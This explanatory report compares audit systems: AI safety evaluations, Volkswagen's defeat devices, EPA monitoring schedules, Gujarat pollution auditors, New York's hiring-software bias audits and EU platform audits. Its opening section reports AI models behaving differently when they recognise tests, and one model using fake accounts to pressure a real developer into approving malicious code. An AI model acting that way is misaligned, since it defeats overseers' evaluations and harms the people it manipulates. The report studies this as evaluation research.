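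*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the test is for.

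According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) also found that awareness had little effect on behaviour when reasoning models put it into words. These studies used different models and tasks, so peralice's result could reflect something new in Fable 5.2 or a peculiarity of one task.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that an audit can err in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Suppose a model recognises 40% of its tests and misbehaves in 2% of all of them. If it never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, its rate in the others is 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3%, and the audit has underestimated the problem. But if it misbehaves in 3.5% of the tests it recognises and 1% of the others, the overall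 rate is still 2% (0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2), and the audit has overestimated the problem. The auditor can't distinguish these cases without knowing which tests the model recognised, and the model often doesn't write this down.

The same question arose in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

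XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that it was being tested, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that an outside evaluator later declined to give any assessment of another Anthropic model for the same reason.

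### More realistic tests and data from real use

Evaluators mainly respond by making tests more like ordinary use. In its audits, Anthropic gives models real tools on isolated computers and sometimes starts from real internal sessions. But Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in these environments can still reveal the test. It uses real sessions sparingly, partly because text written by one model looks unusual to another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

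Another approach is to keep descriptions of specific tests out of models' training data. Cam (2026) proposes this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, but says the case rests heavily on intuition and needs experiments. Researchers can also dampen a model's internal representation of being tested. When Anthropic did this with one Claude model, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the system card quoted by Ivanov. The ordinary audit had probably made that model look somewhat safer than it was.

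In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers take conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details and let the new model continue them. The openings contain no artificial scenario for the model to recognise, because users wrote them for their own purposes. OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed in long-running models, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

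Using real conversations does not entirely prevent models from suspecting a test. A participant in the discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release* noted that models sometimes mention a possible test during ordinary use, for example when a tool returns an error. But the auditor can at least compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference.

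Outside auditors can rarely make that comparison because users' conversations, the most informative evidence about how a model behaves, are private. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share them with independent researchers.

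## Car emissions tests and factory audits in Gujarat

Pollution regulators can compare behaviour during a test with behaviour at other times more easily than AI auditors can, because outsiders can measure exhaust and smoke in the open air without the polluter's help. Pollution control has therefore produced field evidence on how companies respond to inspection, including a randomised experiment, while AI auditing has little such evidence.

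### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a carmaker can sell a car in the United States, it must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets federal emission limits. The test takes place in a laboratory and follows a published procedure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was being tested and turned on full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health.

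Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-governmental International Council on Clean Transportation, found the first signs of this by measuring emissions on the road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which investigated the cars together with EPA, credited their analysis in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory but had found nothing. More laboratory tests would probably not have helped, because the software would have recognised them too.

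About 590,000 cars sold in the United States contained the software, the oldest from model year 2009. The deception had lasted about six years when EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, and the agency still did not know its full extent. In November it accused Volkswagen of using similar software in some larger cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Less than three weeks later, Volkswagen told EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesel models had contained it since 2009.

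Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, or about $7,300 in total for each of the American cars. Prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, and the company had to accept an outside monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. Its fines and compensation had exceeded €32 billion by July 2026, the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. But under the deterrence condition, even a huge penalty has little effect if the company does not expect to be caught, and the official tests gave Volkswagen little reason to expect that.

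A week after the first notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its oversight of manufacturers. It also warned them that it might require tests beyond the usual ones, which makes it harder to write software that recognises every test.

Higher emissions on the road do not alone prove that a manufacturer cheated. In July 2026, the High Court in London ruled on claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had also fitted their diesel cars with illegal devices. The companies denied designing their systems to get round the tests. They largely won this first stage of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad reported that the judge rejected most of the main accusations but found some faults. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles, and its outcome also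 binds about 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers. An auditor who finds a difference between test and ordinary use has good reason to investigate, but still needs to find the cause.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

A known schedule can distort a measurement even if nobody has altered a product to recognise the test. The United States limits the concentration of small particles in outdoor air and uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to check whether counties comply. At most sites, staff collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. To save money, EPA allows many sites to measure the air only every sixth day. It estimated in 1993 that such a site costs about $21,000 a year and a daily one $41,000. EPA also wanted to avoid the administrative costs of a random schedule, so it publishes a calendar of monitoring days before each year begins.

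In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to test whether the air was dirtier on the five days of each six-day cycle when monitors were off. The satellite passes over the United States every morning and estimates the concentration of particles in each 10-by-10-kilometre square from how they scatter and absorb sunlight, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. The data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Because a six-day cycle does not match the seven-day week, monitoring days fall equally often on each day of the week. Few other things that affect pollution follow a six-day cycle, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored days is unusually informative.

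The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly constant over the other five days. The gap was much larger when a county was in danger of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% if the county's readings the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero if recent air quality had been good.

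Zou checked this explanation in places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar:

- Sites that measured particles every day had no gap.
- More than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants mostly followed the same calendar, but no legal limit applied to their readings. They had no gap either.
- When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

After the closures, pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and changed little on other days. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on monitored days instead of moving it to unmonitored ones.

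Even a small gap can matter near a legal limit. Suppose that a county's monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, just within the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time, and that the air is 7% dirtier on the five unmonitored days. The true average is

14.5 × (1 + 0.07 × 5/6) ≈ 15.3

The county breaks the limit, but its official record shows that it complied.

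It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory gains little from polluting less on a monitored day unless others do the same. Local governments have more at stake, since a county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. They also issue public warnings on days of bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it is direct evidence that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

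The gap also depended on how easily local industry could adjust. Counties with many wood product manufacturers were more likely to have a large gap. These plants typically use only about 60% of their capacity and can move production from one day to another. Coal power plants emit more particles in total, but they often run around the clock and would find it expensive to slow down every sixth day.

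The satellite measures the whole column of air below it, not just the air people breathe, and only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. The 1.6% therefore does not translate exactly into a difference at ground level. Zou also cannot observe individual factories, so the evidence on industry shows where large gaps occur but not which plants caused them.

Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor. A random calendar would be hard to keep secret, because staff need to know in advance when to collect the filters, and the local governments that would receive the dates have their own reasons to want clean readings.

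### When an announced inspection works better

Announcing what will be checked sometimes works better than keeping it secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) gives the example of police who want to stop speeding but can watch only a small part of the road. If they hide, drivers know that the chance of meeting them on any mile is small, and may speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers at least slow down there. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school exams. Students who find learning very difficult may give up if anything could be on the exam, but will study the material if they know exactly what the exam requires.

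Whether the regulator should announce its checks depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose a provider has to meet ten requirements and the regulator can check only two. Each violation the regulator finds costs the provider 50. If the regulator announces which two it will check, the provider meets those two as long as each costs less than 50, and ignores the other eight. If the regulator chooses two at random and keeps the choice secret, each requirement has a 20% chance of being checked. The expected penalty for ignoring a requirement is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the provider meets all ten if each costs less than 10 and otherwise meets none.

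| Cost of meeting each requirement | Requirements met if the regulator announces its choice | Requirements met if the choice is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy is much better in the first case and worse in the second. A regulator with a larger budget could change the second result by checking four of the ten requirements in secret. The expected penalty would then rise to 20, and the provider would meet all ten.

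A regulator with no extra money can concentrate its checks on fewer requirements. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random periods of intense surveillance may be the best way for police to minimise crime. In the example, the regulator could draw six of the ten requirements at random each year and announce them, but keep secret which two of the six it will check. Each of the six then has a one-in-three chance of being checked, so the expected penalty for not meeting it is about 16.7. A provider whose costs are 15 per requirement will meet all six, compared with two under full announcement and none under full secrecy.

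All of this assumes that a provider can pass a check only by meeting the requirement. Drivers do slow down for an announced speed trap, and people near an air monitor do breathe cleaner air on monitored days. But Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test without becoming any cleaner on the road. If a company can do this cheaply, announcing the check improves its test result without improving its behavior.

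### The ordinary audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors themselves reported false results, whereas in the earlier cases the inspectors were honest and the problem was what the inspected companies did. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of hiring and paying auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

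Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Highly polluting factories had to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and could fine or close a factory that broke the limits.

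In practice, nobody trusted the reports, so the regulator barely read them. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor known for strictness risked losing business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors must therefore have been skipping measurements and making up the figures.

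### An experiment with 473 factories

The experiment included all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes in 2009:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor, so the factory could not withhold the money.
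- The fee was the same for every audit, at 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the 20% figure, but the visits themselves were unannounced.

In the second year, the researchers added a reward for accuracy, which they measured by comparing each auditor's readings with those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

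Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors who wanted to please a client apparently chose a figure that complied but was not suspiciously low.

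Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as within the limit. Under the new system this fell to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from the programme attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although this estimate is imprecise. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

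At factories whose waste water received no further treatment, the colleges' readings of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203. The limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the limit, but would still leave the average factory at 130. This helps to explain why the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change that could also be due to chance.

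The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and they faced the harshest penalties if an audit reported their pollution accurately. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories that were only moderately over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation, even from an honest audit.

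The average also depends on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the readings were genuine, because these factories had a history of violations and very dirty results in their other samples.

### What the experiment can't separate

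The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Omitting one part might have made the others useless. With a higher fee but no re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent figures. Re-checks would have been a weaker incentive if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

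The reward for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system fell over the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the reward began, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the reward made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

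Factories in both groups, including those under the new rules, still knew in advance when the auditor would visit, and could run their pollution controls harder or their boilers less that day. The auditor's reading could then be accurate but unrepresentative of the rest of the year. The unannounced re-checks made such preparation harder, but at most factories only the scheduled auditor took readings.

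Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might weaken after the two years they studied, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to algorithms

The reforms to auditors' pay are the easiest to apply to algorithmic audits, since the conflict of interest does not depend on what the auditor measures. A firm that audits hiring software and hopes for next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Who pays the auditor also matters for audits of the largest AI models, including in Illinois. Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.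 Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as they probably would with a large AI model that has complicated safeguards.

Re-checks are only partly transferable to algorithmic audits. They caught dishonest auditors in Gujarat because a second laboratory could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet. But a second auditor who uses the same account or research interface as the first may receive the same false answers. To expose this deception, the second measurement has to use a route the provider does not recognise, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did. The provider must also keep the system unchanged between the two measurements, or record any changes, because otherwise an ordinary software update could make an accurate report look false.

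A software company can usually adjust more cheaply than a factory. The wood plants in Zou's study had the spare capacity to work around the monitoring schedule, but they still had to reorganise production for a day. A provider that changes only the answers it gives the auditor loses no business. We should therefore expect more gaming than the 1.6% gap in air pollution suggests, though we can't tell from these studies how much more.

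Cheap software also helps auditors, who can send a system thousands of questions for far less than it costs to run an air monitor. But frequent audits don't solve the problem as frequent air monitoring does. A monitor that runs every day leaves a factory no unmonitored day on which to pollute, and it measures the air that everyone nearby breathes. An auditor who questions an algorithm every day still sees only the answers to their own questions.

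## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Auditors working under New York City's Local Law 144 usually measure bias from records of hiring software's past decisions about real applicants, without running new tests. The software therefore has no test to recognise and can't change its behaviour for one, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. But the companies under audit supply the records, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

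### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the rules reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), software meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same product differently, the law may apply to only one of them.

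The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers only jobs at an office in the city at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to such an office. Software that searches for suitable people who have not yet applied is exempt.

Employers must have the software audited every year. The vendor that built it may commission the audit, and several employers can rely on the same audit if each contributes its own data or is using the software for the first time. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors, and whoever commissions an audit pays for it, as the factories did in Gujarat.

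Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it would cost $547,500 at $1,500 a day.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

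Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to a company, and its software selects 100 of the men and 66 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 44%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

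The demographic parity gap in this example is 0.06. When the software selects few people, the gap can be small even when the impact ratio shows a large disparity. For example, selection rates of 4% and 2% give a gap of 0.02 but an impact ratio of 0.5.

Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no passing score. In one of the sample audits in the city's rules, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. DCWP confirms in its guidance that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

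Discrimination laws make honest publication risky. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 has complied with Local Law 144, but has also given evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine from the city.

### What the ratio leaves out

Because the formula is fixed and public, a vendor can improve the published figure without making hiring fairer. The median is an especially weak part of the formula, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive scores, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

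*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 bias audits that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The law requires a count of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios.

In the first example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, its selection rate for women would be 66 ÷ 200, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.66. If all were women whom it selected, the rate would be 116 ÷ 200, or 58%, which is higher than the rate for men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed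 instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The required audit does not cover age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the law's tests a minimum set. They work for a company that sells software for complying with the law.

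The ratio can also make fair software look biased. Software that gives everyone a 50% chance of selection will still select seven or fewer of a group of 20 about 13% of the time. If the comparison group's selection rate is 50%, the ratio is then 0.7 or less. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, so readers must judge from the published group sizes whether a low ratio could be due to chance.

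If an employer has too few past records, the auditor may use test data. DCWP's only requirement for this data is an explanation of where it came from. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result had no clear connection to how the software treats anyone. Even with real records, an audit that pools several employers' data may include little from the company that publishes it.

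### Employers that published nothing

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

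The roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the law does not cover. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where the students did not find it. It might also have received a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

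Employers appear to publish selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the software.

Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible, because an audit covering every group contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the rate in the Cornell sample, about 42% of audits would include at least one such ratio.

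### What auditors said about their clients

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the first months of the law. Many said it was hard to get data. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to release them, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party.

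The guidance lets employers limit the records to a certain period or region if the summary explains why. One auditor said somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The main advantage of historical records is that the software had no information about the audit when it made its decisions. This advantage is weakened if whoever selects the records can know exactly which ratios they will produce.

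Some clients had no demographic data and claimed that their software therefore couldn't be biased. DCWP forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said it still happened, often based on names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women. Other clients insisted that they must have sent the wrong data when they got bad results.

Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of the software it covers. Clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

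The auditors also disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought they could audit a client's software and also advise the client on fixing it, while others refused to do both or even to call themselves auditors. Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had let one of their own departments do the audit, although the city's rules don't allow anyone who works for the employer to do it.

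### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

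All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in public documents. It does not show how many employers broke the law by not publishing an audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations but received few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

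As a rough estimate, if a violation led to one call, the call had a 25% chance of reaching DCWP, and DCWP then recognised one violation in 17, the chance of detection would be 0.25 ÷ 17, or about 1.5%. A single fine would then have to be 68 times what the employer gained from the violation to deter it. The true chance of detection could be higher, because the 17 violations were only potential ones and several applicants might complain about the same employer. It could also be lower, because most applicants have no way to know that an employer used software covered by the law to reject them.

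It is unclear how much DCWP could have done without complaints. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The law allows the city's lawyers to go to court over a violation and does not require a complaint first.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had barely used. But it declined to search routinely for violations that no one had complained about, to find out why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. In January 2026, DLA Piper was advising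 employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, though DCWP had so far only promised the improvements.

### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that lend a product credibility without seriously examining it. Some of the material that Gerchick and colleagues collected fits this description. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that software had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone.

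The charge doesn't fit every audit, since more than half contain at least one ratio that could interest a regulator or a lawyer. The audits probably haven't misled many job seekers, because even trained students struggled to find the reports. Employers choosing software may be a more receptive audience, but none of these studies measured whether an audit helps a vendor sell.

Defenders reply that a weak first law can still build a profession and a public record. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Some evidence supports this. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out criteria for auditing under the law. Some clients began documenting their AI systems because of an audit, and one employer told Wright and colleagues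 that it had decided against using such software for jobs in New York.

The auditing profession so far has no accreditation or agreed rules on independence, and some firms earn more from advising clients than from auditing them. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the public record is mostly the work of volunteers and researchers. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and saving the reports. Some companies replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

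Their effort did help the state. The 32 companies that DCWP examined came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick and one of her co-authors work. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could repeat the city's review and see how much the city had missed.

The record still can't show whether hiring has become fairer, because employers largely decide what goes into it. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using the software. If the city did both, an employer that used such software without a registered audit would clearly be breaking the law.

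## The European Union's yearly platform audits and its own inspection powers

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines need an audit, whereas employers in New York decide this for themselves. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and each must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The Commission also investigates these companies itself, so we can compare the auditors' conclusions with its later findings.

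The list includes Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X, Wikipedia and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Their new duties begin at the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

### The rules for auditors

Under Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform pays for its own audit and chooses the auditor. It must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to relevant data and premises. The audit covers any voluntary codes the platform has signed and all its duties under the Act's third chapter, from publishing contact details to reducing risks to elections and children.

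The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result. A platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years, whereas Gujarat required a change after three.

These rules allow an audit firm to have other business with the platform it audits. Many of the firms in the first round already had relationships with the companies they audited, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

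The European Commission's detailed rules for the audits (2023) require "reasonable" assurance, an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor's conclusion on the platform's compliance with each obligation is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

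If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends improvements and the platform has a month to respond with an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty, but the Commission can use it as evidence in an investigation.

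### Three rounds of results

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in 2024 (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

The fullest comparison of the first two rounds is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), although KPMG is one of the auditors. Of the 23 services in the 2025 round, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating their compliance with so many of their obligations.

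The overall opinions make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do. In 2025, auditors reached negative conclusions on only 6% of individual obligations, down from 11% the year before. But if a service has 75 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁷⁵, or about 99%.

Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and those with comments fell from 17% to 15%. The three 2025 shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. For some important duties, that was a substantial part of the total:

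| Duty, 2025 audits | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most critical of the last duty, for which they can check whether a notice arrived on time and contained the required information. Deciding whether a platform has done enough to protect elections or children is much harder, and on these questions auditors more often added comments than failed the platform.

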